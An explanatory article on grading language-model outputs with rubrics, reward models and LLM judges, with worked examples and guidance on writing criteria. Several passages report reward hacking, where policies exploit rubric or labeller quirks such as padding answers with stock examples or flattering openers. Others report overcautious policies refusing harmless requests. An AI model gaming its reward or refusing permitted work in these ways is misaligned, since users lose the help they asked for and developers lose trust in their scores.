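# Grading AI Outputs Against Stated Criteria: Rubrics, Reward Models and Human Raters

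## What does it mean for a grade to rest on stated criteria?

Developers train and test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by scoring the models' answers. A *grader* is any person or system that assigns such a score. Some graders score an answer from an overall impression. Others decide whether it meets each requirement on a written list, then compute the score from those decisions. Teachers call such a list a *rubric*, and AI developers have adopted both the word and the method.

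Many tasks can be graded without stated criteria. A program can run code against a set of tests, or compare a sum with the correct number. Advice, essays and explanations cannot be checked this way, and people often ask for them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of the prompts customers had sent to OpenAI's early models, while classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent. Developers later trained models on rewards that a machine could verify, which worked well in mathematics and programming but left open-ended work without an equivalent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, attributes the use of rubrics in training partly to that gap.

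A score matters most when a model learns from it. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the *policy*, writes an answer. A grader returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the policy moves towards whatever the grader scores highly, including things nobody meant to reward.

The training method that made chatbots usable based its reward on human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking records which answer a person liked better, but not why. Two contractors preferred the same answer of a pair about 73 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, reported the same 73 percent agreement among the project's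 researchers, and about 95 percent on comparisons they had discussed with one another. The increase suggests that some of the disagreement came from unstated standards, although this wasn't a controlled experiment and people who confer tend to converge anyway.

No team can pay people to read every answer that a policy writes during training, so a *reward model* stands in for them: a learned grader whose score trains another model. The one that Ouyang and colleagues built takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, *r*. They fitted it to the contractors' rankings so that, for two answers A and B to the same prompt,

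probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If a reward model gives responses A and B equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. If A scores one point higher, it is preferred about 73 percent of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 2.4 means nothing by itself. The grading standard is encoded in the model's billions of parameters, and nobody can read it from them.

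An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade. The developer gives it the task, the answer and grading instructions in ordinary language, and it outputs a score or a yes or no. A judge can also serve as a reward model by supplying the reward in training. Judges are appealing because a developer can change the standard by editing the instructions. But with an instruction as vague as "rate this answer from 1 to 5", the judge's standard is about as hidden as that of the reward model above.

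Hidden standards cause practical problems. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked possible answers to requests about self-harm. Some annotators favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. The rankings showed only that these answers were preferred, not why. Fixing a fault like this often means collecting new data or relabelling old data, which is slow and expensive.

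### The parts of a rubric

In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997), James Popham, an American specialist in educational testing, divides a modern rubric into criteria, descriptions of quality and a scoring strategy. He traces the word "rubric" to the Latin for red. Medieval monks began each main section of a book with a large red letter, and the word came to mean a heading.

In AI grading, a *criterion* is one requirement that the grader judges separately. A *level descriptor* is the text that describes what an answer must be like to earn a given point on a scale. A *verdict* is the grader's decision on one criterion, and *aggregation* is the rule that combines the verdicts into one score. *Analytic grading* means scoring each criterion separately, while *holistic grading* means making one judgement of the whole answer, even if the grader has a list of criteria in mind.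 A grader may also receive a *reference answer*, which is a correct or model answer to compare with the one being graded.

Education specialists tend to reserve "rubric" for a standard with several described levels and call a list of yes-or-no items a checklist, while AI researchers call both rubrics. Chen and colleagues call the yes-or-no kind "atomic" and regard holistic scoring as a forerunner of rubrics.

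A small task shows the difference between the approaches. A model must explain to a twelve-year-old why the sky is blue. One grader receives only the question "How good is this, 1 to 5?". Another receives five criteria:

1. The answer includes the fact that air scatters blue light more than red light.
2. The answer gives no false cause.
3. The answer explains every technical term it contains.
4. The answer uses an everyday example.
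5. The answer stays under 150 words.

Suppose the policy writes 130 words that explain the scattering correctly, mention the red of a sunset as an example, and use the word "wavelength" without explaining it. The first grader gives a 4. The second grader answers no on the third criterion and yes on the rest, which makes 4 out of 5 if the yeses are simply counted. Only the second grade shows that the response lost a point for not explaining "wavelength".

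All five are *descriptive criteria*. Each concerns what is or is not in the answer, so a grader can check it without judging whether the answer is good. The University of Florida course page *3.1 Rubrics* quotes the assessment researcher Susan Brookhart as saying that rubrics are "descriptive and not evaluative" and that the scorer matches the work to a description. Evaluative wording leaves the scorer to decide what counts as good. Popham mocks commercial rubrics whose top level is "a superior response to the task", because that wording doesn't tell a teacher what makes a response superior.

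Matching still requires judgement, as the blue-sky list shows. A program can count the words, but a grader needs some physics to spot a false cause, since many people believe that the sky reflects the sea. Somebody also has to decide whether "molecule" is a technical term for a twelve-year-old. Level descriptors can also leave gaps. An inaccurate graph with perfect labels, for example, fits no level of the model rubric that Popham prints for drawing a graph. That rubric gives three points for complete accuracy with all labels appropriate, two for almost complete accuracy with almost all labels appropriate, and one for an inaccurate graph with fewer than half of its labels appropriate.

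### From classrooms to model training

Educators argued over what it means to grade by stated criteria for a century before AI developers did. In 1912 Milo Hillegas published a scale of sample compositions for teachers to compare with their pupils' work, with Jane Austen and the Brontës near the top and gibberish he had written himself at the bottom. A critic compared it to weighing things with a yardstick, according to *What Is Old Is New Again*, a history of writing assessment. Scales for separate elements of writing followed in the 1920s. In 1961 Paul Diederich and two colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, analysed the comments of readers who had sorted papers only by their own preferences, and found five factors behind the sorting: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. By 1974 he had turned these into a slip with eight criteria and descriptions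 of high, middle and low work, and the word "rubric" appeared in a 1977 monograph on evaluating writing, according to *An assessment beach read* (Suskie, 2015). Holistic scoring, which gives each paper a single overall mark, developed over the same period. In 1966 other researchers showed that readers could give fairly consistent overall marks if they first discussed sample papers until they reached a consensus. In AI, the turn to stated rules came with Sparrow, a dialogue system from DeepMind described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Glaese, McAleese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for it and had human raters judge compliance with each rule separately. In 2024 Mu and colleagues replaced the raters with a language model, split OpenAI's safety policy into yes-or-no propositions such as "contains a short apology", and fed the results directly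 into the reward. From 2025 onwards, methods such as Rubrics as Rewards extended the idea beyond safety to general *rubric-based reinforcement learning*, in which a judge's verdicts on a rubric supply the reward.

### What stated criteria should buy, and how they fail

Stated criteria are meant to produce a score that people can trace, dispute and correct. In the blue-sky case, a developer can trace the lost point to the third criterion. Someone defending the answer can dispute the verdict by pointing to a sentence that explains "wavelength", if there is one. If parents report that children find the explanations dull, someone can add a criterion without ranking thousands of answers again. With an unexplained score of 4, people can do little more than ask for a second opinion.

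Narrower questions may also help graders agree. Glaese and colleagues had raters assess the same conversations against specific harm rules and against one general rule about harm. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters scored 0.53 on whether the system had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on the general rule. Agreement between raters is evidence of *reliability*, which is how far a score stays the same when the grader or the occasion changes. It does not establish *validity*, which is how far the score measures the quality it should measure, because raters can agree perfectly while judging the wrong quality.

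A rubric can fail because its criteria are wrong. The five blue-sky criteria would pass an answer written in disconnected fragments that no child could follow. The Sparrow team had the same problem when people tried to provoke harm of any kind. At least 19 of 566 such conversations contained harms that none of the specific rules covered. Weights can be wrong as well. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, catalogue nine faults in rubrics, from subjective wording to missing criteria, and report that 10 of 48 rubrics by human experts gave more credit to the less essential requirements. A language model playing five expert personas decided what was essential, so the count measures disagreement between the human experts and a model. It doesn't prove that the experts were mistaken, but disagreement on a fifth of the rubrics suggests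 that some of them were.

A grader can misapply even sound criteria. It might accept "the air bends blue light" as a statement about scattering, or overlook a technical term. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 single verdicts about whether a model's answer met a criterion. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks use as their judge, reached 84 percent on the easier cases and 56 percent on the hard ones, where guessing would give 50. OpenAI's o3 did best on the hard cases with 85 percent, but it was also one of the two models used to decide the correct labels for those cases, which gave it an advantage. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had no role in the labeling, scored 83. The hard set contains only verdicts on which four other judges had disagreed, so the scores on it don't represent ordinary grading. Newer judges may well do better.

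The remaining danger is that the policy can exploit the criteria or the grader's habits in applying them. A rubric that works well for testing finished models can fail when it is used to train one. If the fourth blue-sky criterion earns a point for an everyday example, the policy can learn to add "just like at sunset" to every answer, and the judge will keep awarding the point while the explanations get no clearer. Researchers call this *reward hacking*: the trained score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls or stays flat. Using human graders does not by itself prevent this. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with rewards learned from people's choices, warned that models have an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process, and that high marks from the same labellers show only that the model has learned to suit them. Popham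 had seen a similar problem in classrooms, where teachers drilled pupils on one performance test until they mistook the test for the skill, and the pupils then struggled with a different test of the same skill.

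## How do learned graders use criteria?

Written criteria can enter a learned grader through the instructions for the people who label its training data, the list of scores it must produce, or the prompt that an LLM judge receives with each answer. Some graders generate their own criteria. Where the criteria enter largely determines how much of a score a reviewer can trace back to them.

### Scalar preference models

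Ouyang and colleagues fitted their reward model to human rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Each answer has a strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for A, and the formula is the earlier one in another form. During training, an algorithm takes a pair in which a person preferred A and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss:

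loss = −ln P(A preferred to B)

The loss is 0.31 if A already leads by one point and 1.31 if A trails by one point, and training changes the parameters more in the second case.

Neither formula includes any criteria. Even if a team gives its annotators a careful rubric, the reward model is trained only on their choices and has to infer the standard from those.

Mu and colleagues gave annotators detailed guidelines for rating answers to unsafe requests from 1 to 7, and the annotators had several months of practice with similar guidelines. Yet the first policy trained on the resulting data refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The researchers traced this to the comparison data, which included too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests, so the reward model had little evidence that such refusals were bad. The guidelines were sound, but the team had to repair the data.

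A reviewer can test a scalar model by editing an answer and scoring it again. For example, they could delete the word "wavelength" from the blue-sky answer and see whether the score rises. This would show how the model treats one edit to one answer, but not whether it has learned anything general about unexplained terms.

### From Sparrow to rule-based rewards

In 2022, two systems used written rules more directly in reward modelling. For Sparrow, DeepMind trained a second reward model that took a rule and a conversation and estimated whether Sparrow had broken the rule. This required human judgements on more than 14,000 conversations, according to Mu and colleagues. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced much of that labour with a language model, which compared pairs of answers against a written principle. Its choices were then used to train a reward model. The principles were general, such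 as picking the less harmful response, so they left the definition of harm to the language model. The final reward model again produced a single score, and the principles were only implicit in its parameters.

Rule-based rewards, which OpenAI published in 2024, skipped that last step. Mu and colleagues began with a policy that assigns each request a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance. In a hard refusal, the model briefly apologises and says it can't help. In a soft refusal, it declines with more care, for example by acknowledging the distress of someone who asks about methods of self-harm. Most of the yes-or-no propositions the team drew from this policy are descriptive, such as whether an answer criticises the user's values. The proposition "helpful" takes much more judgement, because it requires a complete and accurate response.

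For each proposition, an LLM judge received the conversation with some worked examples and had to output yes or no. The team used the probabilities of the two words to estimate how likely the proposition was to be true. A linear formula then combined the estimates:

total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here, r is the score from an ordinary preference model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a probability from the judge, and each w is a weight. N was between 18 and 23, depending on the type of response. A few φ values represented classes of answer, such as "ideal" or "unacceptable", and the team calculated them by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions.

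Suppose the policy should refuse a request, and the weights are 1 for an apology, 2 for a clear refusal and −3 for judgemental language. An answer that apologises, refuses and calls the request reprehensible might get probabilities of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.95 for these features, and their weighted sum would add 0.11 to the reward. If the answer left out the judgemental language, the last probability might fall to 0.02, and the answer would add 2.90 to the reward.

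To fit the real weights, the team had a model write four answers to each prompt whose faults were known. For a request that called for a hard refusal, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the forbidden content. The behaviour policy already determined how the answers ranked. The fitting procedure penalised the formula whenever it didn't score the better answer of a pair at least one point higher. Because there were only about 20 weights, fitting them took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

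A reviewer of this design can read the propositions, the judge's probability for each and the weights, and can also check the judge's accuracy. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand. Their largest judge matched those labels 94 percent of the time, and the smallest matched them 44 percent of the time. The researchers had tuned the judge's prompts on the same 518 answers, so these figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy somewhat. The helpfulness score r, which is also part of the total, remains opaque. It had some effect, since the policy refused harmless requests slightly more often when the team left r out for the safety prompts.

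Researchers on the team then compared the finished policies without knowing which was which. The policy trained with rules avoided disallowed content in 97 percent of its answers and refused 3 percent of harmless requests. A policy trained on human safety ratings avoided disallowed content in 100 percent of its answers but refused 15 percent of harmless requests. Both methods used written criteria, so the comparison was roughly a test of two ways to build criteria into the reward, although the two runs also used different example answers.

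Later safety work kept the rule-by-rule judge but ran into smaller practical problems. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) first used Llama 3 70B to rate how well an answer followed each rule on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ratings were mostly 0, 0.5 or 1. It switched to yes-or-no probabilities, but many rules were irrelevant to the conversation, such as a rule about animal protection beside a question about cybercrime. The final score was the probability of yes minus the probability of no, which stays near zero when both are low because the rule doesn't apply. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for training reasoning models to be safe, adds written scoring guidelines for both the model's reasoning and its final answer. With the guidelines, the judge's scores were closer to those of human annotators.

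### Attribute reward models

An attribute reward model predicts a score for each of several named qualities, and a formula combines the scores into the reward. Nvidia's 2024 HelpSteer2 dataset can be used to train such a model. Annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a network learns to predict the ratings.

Suppose such a model scores a short explanation of why the sky is blue 3.5 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, and a longer one 3.6 and 3. If correctness has a weight of 1, verbosity has a weight of −0.3, and the other qualities are equal, the short explanation wins by 3.2 to 2.7. A reviewer can see that length decided the result. If that seems wrong, the developer can change the weight without collecting new ratings, which isn't possible with a scalar preference model.

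ArmoRM, another reward model from 2024, predicts scores for 19 qualities and uses a second, smaller network to set their weights for each prompt. Safety can then count for more in a request about explosives than in a request for a poem. However, a reviewer can read the weights for any prompt but not the reason for them, because they also come from a trained network.

The larger weakness is that the criteria are only labels on the scores. Annotators may have worked from a definition of correctness, but the network learned only from their ratings, so its standard for each criterion is as hidden as the scalar model's single standard. A correctness score of 3.5 doesn't identify which sentence was wrong, and a developer who disagrees with the annotators' idea of coherence has to pay for new ratings.

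### Judges with a checklist

An LLM judge with a checklist receives the criteria in words every time it grades. *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives a formula for the usual arrangement, in which the judge sees the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and must output True or False. The answer earns the criterion's weight if the output is True and nothing otherwise. The blue-sky rubric would take five calls, and a reviewer could read all five verdicts in the record.

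According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the items in a good checklist should draw on expert knowledge, cover several sides of quality and carry weights that reflect their importance. Each item should also make sense to a judge that sees nothing else. Negative items can describe common or dangerous errors.

A judge can also score how well an output satisfies a criterion, as the one in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training AI agents that write research reports, does for one criterion at a time. Under its instructions, general background on the topic must not earn a high score on a factual criterion. On a logical criterion, the report must make the comparison or reach the conclusion that the criterion asks for, and reading smoothly is not enough.

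A checklist can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks. A judge that misunderstands the physics of scattering will misapply the first blue-sky criterion, however carefully it is worded. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) give the judge a source passage that the policy never sees. They compare the result to an examiner with an answer key.

The team, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, started with about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A large language model turned them into questions, each with a passage and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. Each criterion lists the elements an answer must contain, the terms to expect and a way to verify them. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, answers from memory. The judge receives the passage, question, answer and rubric, and gives each criterion a score between zero and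 its full weight. The reward is the sum of those scores divided by the total weight, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

In training, the policy writes 32 answers to each question. The algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward of the other 31 and divides by the spread of all 32 rewards. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. If all 32 get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that question. This happens when the grader can only pass or fail an answer and a weak policy fails every time. A rubric makes ties less common. Five yes-or-no criteria with suitably different weights can produce up to 32 different totals, so a half-right answer can score higher than a hopeless one.

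The policy is trained on one score per answer, not on the individual verdicts, and the algorithm applies the same adjustment to every word of the answer. It therefore treats an answer that omitted a caveat the same as one that used the wrong term if both lost the same number of points. Reviewers can see the breakdown by criterion in the record.

Bhattarai and colleagues also argue that separate criteria reduce random error. If the judge's errors on the criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total shrinks by a factor they call the effective number of criteria:

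effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Five equally weighted criteria have an effective number of 5. If one criterion has a weight of 6 and the other four have a weight of 1 each, the effective number drops to 2.5, because the heavy criterion dominates the score. The argument depends on errors being independent across criteria, and the paper acknowledges that shared errors don't average out. Its judge scores the whole rubric in one call, so a misreading of the answer could easily affect several criteria.

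Training raised the policy's share of the available reward on unseen questions from 26.1 to 71.7 percent. The same model trained only on example answers earned 41.8 percent. But the same judge produced the rewards in both training and this test, so the policy may have partly learned that judge's tendencies. The paper reports no comparison with human graders or another judge, and the results come from a single training run.

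Tests that don't involve the judge are more informative. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 24.2 to 32.3 percent. The model started near chance, since guessing among the four options would give 25 percent, and some of the improvement may come from better handling of the format. Scores on two mathematics tests rose by between one and three points. The model seems to have improved at more than scoring well with the judge, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that was due to the rubric, the hidden passage or the extra training.

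### Graders that write their own principles

A fixed checklist covers only the tasks that somebody foresaw. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a recent trend towards reward models that state their criteria before they judge, some of which generate the criteria themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues built one such model, DeepSeek-GRM, at the Chinese company DeepSeek and describe it in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). GRM stands for generative reward model, a grader that writes text from which a program extracts the scores.

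The grader takes in a prompt and one or more answers. It writes a set of principles for that prompt, then critiques the answers against them, and finally scores each answer from 1 to 10, all in plain language that a reviewer can read. Given two explanations of why the sky is blue, it might write that an answer should be accurate and suitable for a twelve-year-old, discuss both explanations on those points, and score them 6 and 8.

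DeepSeek trained the grader in two stages. In the first, existing models wrote many sets of principles, critiques and scores for answers with known labels. The team discarded the sets whose scores disagreed with the labels, along with the cases that a model got right every time, and trained on the rest. The second stage was reinforcement learning. When there were several answers, the grader received a reward of +1 if it gave the highest score to the answer labelled best, and −1 if it didn't.

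That reward doesn't measure the quality of the principles, so a strange principle earns as much as a sensible one if the grader ranks the right answer first. Training improves the principles only to the extent that good ones lead to correct rankings. It is reasonable to hope they do, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that a principle is sound because the grader scores well.

An early experiment by the team shows that self-written criteria may add little. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1 percent of the time with no principles and 75.9 percent with principles it had written itself. Accuracy rose to 77.8 percent when the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, but some gain was almost guaranteed because that filter used the correct labels. Gemma 2, a smaller model from Google, improved from 59.1 to 64.0 percent on these comparisons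 when it used its own principles, but it did not improve on a test of instruction following.

Training made the principles more useful. The finished grader averaged 69.9 across several benchmarks, and 67.5 without the principle-writing step. Liu and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry model on the same base model with all the data it could use. It averaged 68.6, scoring 66.7 to the grader's 59.8 on questions with verifiable answers, but 57.9 to the grader's 69.0 on another benchmark, RMB. ArmoRM, with less than a third as many parameters, had a published average of 69.2, though it was trained on different data. Given these figures, readability and breadth are stronger reasons than accuracy to use explicit principles.

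Grading an answer more than once can help with a generative reward model because it can write new principles on each attempt, whereas a scalar model returns the same score every time. Adding up the scores from 32 attempts raised DeepSeek-GRM's average to 71.0. DeepSeek then trained a scalar model to rate each attempt and kept only the better half, which raised the average to 72.8. The most accurate version of DeepSeek-GRM therefore depends on a score that comes with no explanation to select which written judgments to count.

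*RM-R1* (2025) describes a family of graders that work in a similar way. They sort tasks by type and write out a chain of rubrics with reasons before they judge. They matched or beat commercial and open reward models on three benchmarks. The paper also reports that the graders faithfully follow their own criteria, but it bases this on a reading of examples, which is weak support for a general claim.

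Written criteria can at least be checked for faults. *C2* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics for a grader. The researchers inspected 80 rubrics from before this training and 80 from after it, without knowing which were which. Of the rubrics written before training, 17 left out an important requirement of the prompt, compared with 8 of those written after. A grader that followed one of these incomplete rubrics perfectly would have missed the requirement too. Chen and colleagues regard criteria that models generate and revise during their own training as the newest stage in the history of rubrics, and they report substantial problems with the quality of such criteria.

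### What Moonshot reports about Kimi K2

DeepSeek presented its grader as a research result and left its use in training other models to future work. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a grader that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used to train a product. The model, K2, learned mathematics and programming from automatic checks. For creative writing and open questions, it graded itself. It wrote several answers to a prompt, then compared them in pairs against written rubrics and ranked them.

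The rubrics came in three groups. Core rubrics describe broad qualities, such as clarity, relevance and a natural flow of conversation. Prescriptive rubrics are much narrower and are meant to prevent reward hacking. One forbids answers that begin by complimenting the user or the question, and another forbids sentences that explain why the answer is good. For the third group, Moonshot's data team wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. The prescriptive rubrics are almost purely descriptive criteria, since anyone can check whether an answer opens with "Good question!", while the core rubrics leave far more to the critic's judgment.

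Moonshot could mark certain rubrics as mandatory, but the critic could still weigh rubrics against what the report calls its "internal priors". Someone who had the full text of every rubric therefore couldn't work out why one answer ranked above another. Moonshot also kept updating the critic during training on tasks with verifiable answers, to tie its judgement of essays and advice to evidence from those tasks. As a result, the critic may have applied the same rubric differently at the start and end of training.

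Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even where the matter is uncertain, because they reward a single clear recommendation and penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong". It attributes the penalty to its prescriptive rules, but neither of the two rules printed in the report mentions hedging. The critic may have had a longer list, or the rule against self-justification may have covered more than its wording suggests. An outside reader can't tell which from the report.

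K2's developers also used rubrics to select training data. Each simulated tool-use task came with a rubric listing the conditions for success, the expected use of tools and points to check along the way. A judge compared each attempt with the rubric, and only successful attempts went into the training set. For complex instructions, the team used code to check things like length, alongside an LLM judge, and added a separate check for false claims in an answer that an instruction had been followed.

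| Design | Who sets the criteria | Who applies them | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar preference model | Annotators, from their own standards or from guidelines | Annotators, when they choose between answers; the model then imitates their choices | The final score, and how it moves when someone edits the answer |
| Rule-based rewards | The developer, as true-or-false propositions | An LLM judge, with fitted weights for its verdicts | Each proposition, its probability and its weight, but not the reasons behind the helpfulness score |
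| Attribute reward model | The designers of the rating scheme, as named qualities | Annotators, when they rate the training data; the model then predicts their ratings | The score for each quality and the weights |
| LLM judge with a fixed checklist | Experts, developers or another model, before grading starts | An LLM judge, sometimes with a source passage hidden from the policy | Each criterion, verdict and weight, and the source passage if there is one |
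| Generative reward model | The grader, afresh for each prompt | The same grader | The principles, the critique and the scores, including whether the principles suit the task |

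## How should a criterion be written?

One badly chosen word in a judge's checklist can cause the same grading error thousands of times. People who write rubrics for AI systems have settled on similar rules for avoiding this. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) gave six such rules to the native speakers who wrote their questions and rubrics. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, defines rubric faults that correspond to most of those rules. The rules rest mainly on experience, and researchers have tested only a few of them.

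### What the grader should look for

A criterion should be descriptive, because graders apply different standards to a word such as "insightful". *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for grading with rubrics, reports a test in which two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, applied 931 expert-written criteria to answers from three AI research systems. The judges disagreed on 27.9 percent of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15 percent of verdicts about enumeration and depth. This is only rough evidence that wording matters, because the researchers grouped the criteria by keyword, and critical analysis may be harder to grade whatever the wording.

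*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guidance for developers, says that two experts working separately should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. One criterion in its own sample rubric for a refund conversation, "Resolution was clearly explained", would probably fail this test, because two experts could easily disagree about what is clear.

Each criterion should test one thing. "The answer is short and uses an example" has no right verdict for a long answer with an example. One judge might fail the answer for its length while another passes it for the example, and the record wouldn't show why. Abdoli and colleagues split any criterion that joined several conditions with "and". But not every criterion containing "and" needs splitting. One that requires a comparison between blue and red light should stay whole, because neither half would deserve credit alone.

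*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that graders agreed closely when each criterion covered one thing and needed no outside information. Agreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with human graders was 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. The team credits the design of the criteria, but the reported figures include no comparison with criteria of another design, and graders may agree more easily about code than about other work.

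A criterion should also state the required content, not just the topic. Abdoli and colleagues give "Mentions the capital of Canada" as a bad criterion and replace it with one that names Ottawa. If several answers are acceptable, the criterion should list them, as their example about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics does with the three winners. The judge can then check a response without already knowing the answer, which matters most when the judge knows little about the subject. In the Arabic study, automated grading went wrong mainly on criteria that relied on a native speaker's sense of the culture without spelling it out.

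A criterion that names the expected content is stricter, so its writer also has to decide which near misses to accept. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults, and ran the model with less restrictive software, the score rose to 95 percent.

A criterion should state what to ignore as carefully as what to score. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scoring instructions for a set of school essays. Raters must ignore errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar, because the pupils wrote a first draft in 45 minutes and could have corrected such errors with more time. Without that instruction, only some raters would deduct marks for spelling.

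### Repeated faults, levels and exceptions

Two criteria shouldn't penalize an answer for the same fault. Suppose the blue-sky rubric contained both "gives no false cause" and "does not claim that the sky reflects the sea". An answer with the sea myth would lose two points for one sentence, while an answer with a different myth would lose one. A writer can check for this by asking whether a single deletion would fix both failures, as deleting the sea sentence would here. But an answer that gives the sea myth and never mentions scattering has two separate faults, because deleting the myth would not add the missing cause.

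If a criterion has a scale, every level needs its own description. Otherwise graders have to guess what separates a 2 from a 3. The levels should also cover every possible answer, which Popham's rubric for drawing graphs failed to do. A four-level version of the blue-sky criterion on technical terms might read:

- 3 points: the answer explains every technical term it uses.
- 2 points: it explains at least half of them, but not all.
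- 1 point: it explains at least one, but fewer than half.
- 0 points: it explains none of them.

Writing such levels takes skill. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) observe in *iRULER* that unskilled writers tend to separate the levels poorly, which makes the rubric ambiguous and lowers agreement between raters. Their software grades a user's rubric against a second rubric that describes good rubrics, then suggests improvements. In an experiment with 36 people, the software improved the rubrics they wrote, although the quality scores came from an LLM judge that the team had checked against human experts.

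Extra levels can also make agreement harder. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 101 research tasks with 2,593 human-written criteria. It compared LLM judges with nine human annotators using macro F1, a measure of matching verdicts that gives each type of verdict equal weight and reaches 1 when all match. With two verdicts, satisfied or not, the judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76. Adding a third verdict, "partially satisfied", lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of that fall occurs simply because a third option gives judges another way to be wrong. But judges must also decide how much counts as partial, and a general label can't define that for every criterion.

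Some criteria don't apply to some answers. An explanation of the blue sky that contains no technical terms hasn't failed to explain them, but it would fit both the top and bottom levels of the four-level scale above, since it leaves no term unexplained and also explains none. Graders therefore need a "not applicable" verdict or a rule for such cases. InfoBench, an instruction-following test that Huynh and colleagues used, has a harsh rule. If a criterion asks whether the second sentence is compound and the answer has only one sentence, the grader must answer no.

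A judge may be unable to tell whether an answer meets a criterion, which is different from the criterion not applying. For example, the answer may cite a study that the judge can't check. Anthropic advises developers to let the judge return "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't invent a reason for a verdict. *Autorubric* has a skip option for criteria that the judge can't assess. Developers should look at which criteria judges often skip, since those criteria may depend on information nobody supplied.

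A rubric also needs criteria for what an answer must leave out. If it only rewards what an answer includes, a long answer that covers everything and adds three errors can get full marks. Similarly, when Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot, the team added questions the model should answer from memory, because testing only questions that called for a search could have produced a model that searched for almost everything. This kind of imbalance does the most harm in training, where a policy learns to exploit it.

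Abdoli and colleagues had native speakers list what an answer had to include before any model answered, then add penalties for the errors in each answer. Adding penalties afterwards catches errors that nobody foresaw, but it is impractical in training, where the policy keeps producing new answers and the judge needs all the criteria in advance.

Negative wording can also lead judges to record the wrong grade. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested judges on a criterion that an answer met only if it asked the user no follow-up questions. The answer they made up for the test was just a follow-up question. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer should fail, but recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also recorded it as met, without an explanation. This was one test item, so it doesn't show how often judges make the mistake. A sensible precaution is to describe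 the fault itself and give it a negative weight, as Sharma and colleagues do. The criterion would then be "The answer asks a follow-up question", and an answer that met it would lose points.

### Three bad criteria, rewritten

Suppose a draft of the blue-sky rubric had three criteria: "clear", "accurate and engaging" and "mentions light". The first is evaluative, the second combines two evaluative demands, and the third names a topic. The table replaces them with five descriptive criteria, each with one borderline answer that gets a yes and one that gets a no. A yes adds a point in every row except "accurate", where it subtracts one.

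| Draft | Rewritten criterion | Borderline answer: yes | Borderline answer: no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The answer explains each of these words that it uses, in the same sentence or the next: wavelength, molecule, spectrum, refraction. If it uses none of them, the criterion does not apply. | "Blue light has a shorter wavelength, which means its waves are closer together." | "Blue light has a shorter wavelength, so it scatters more." |
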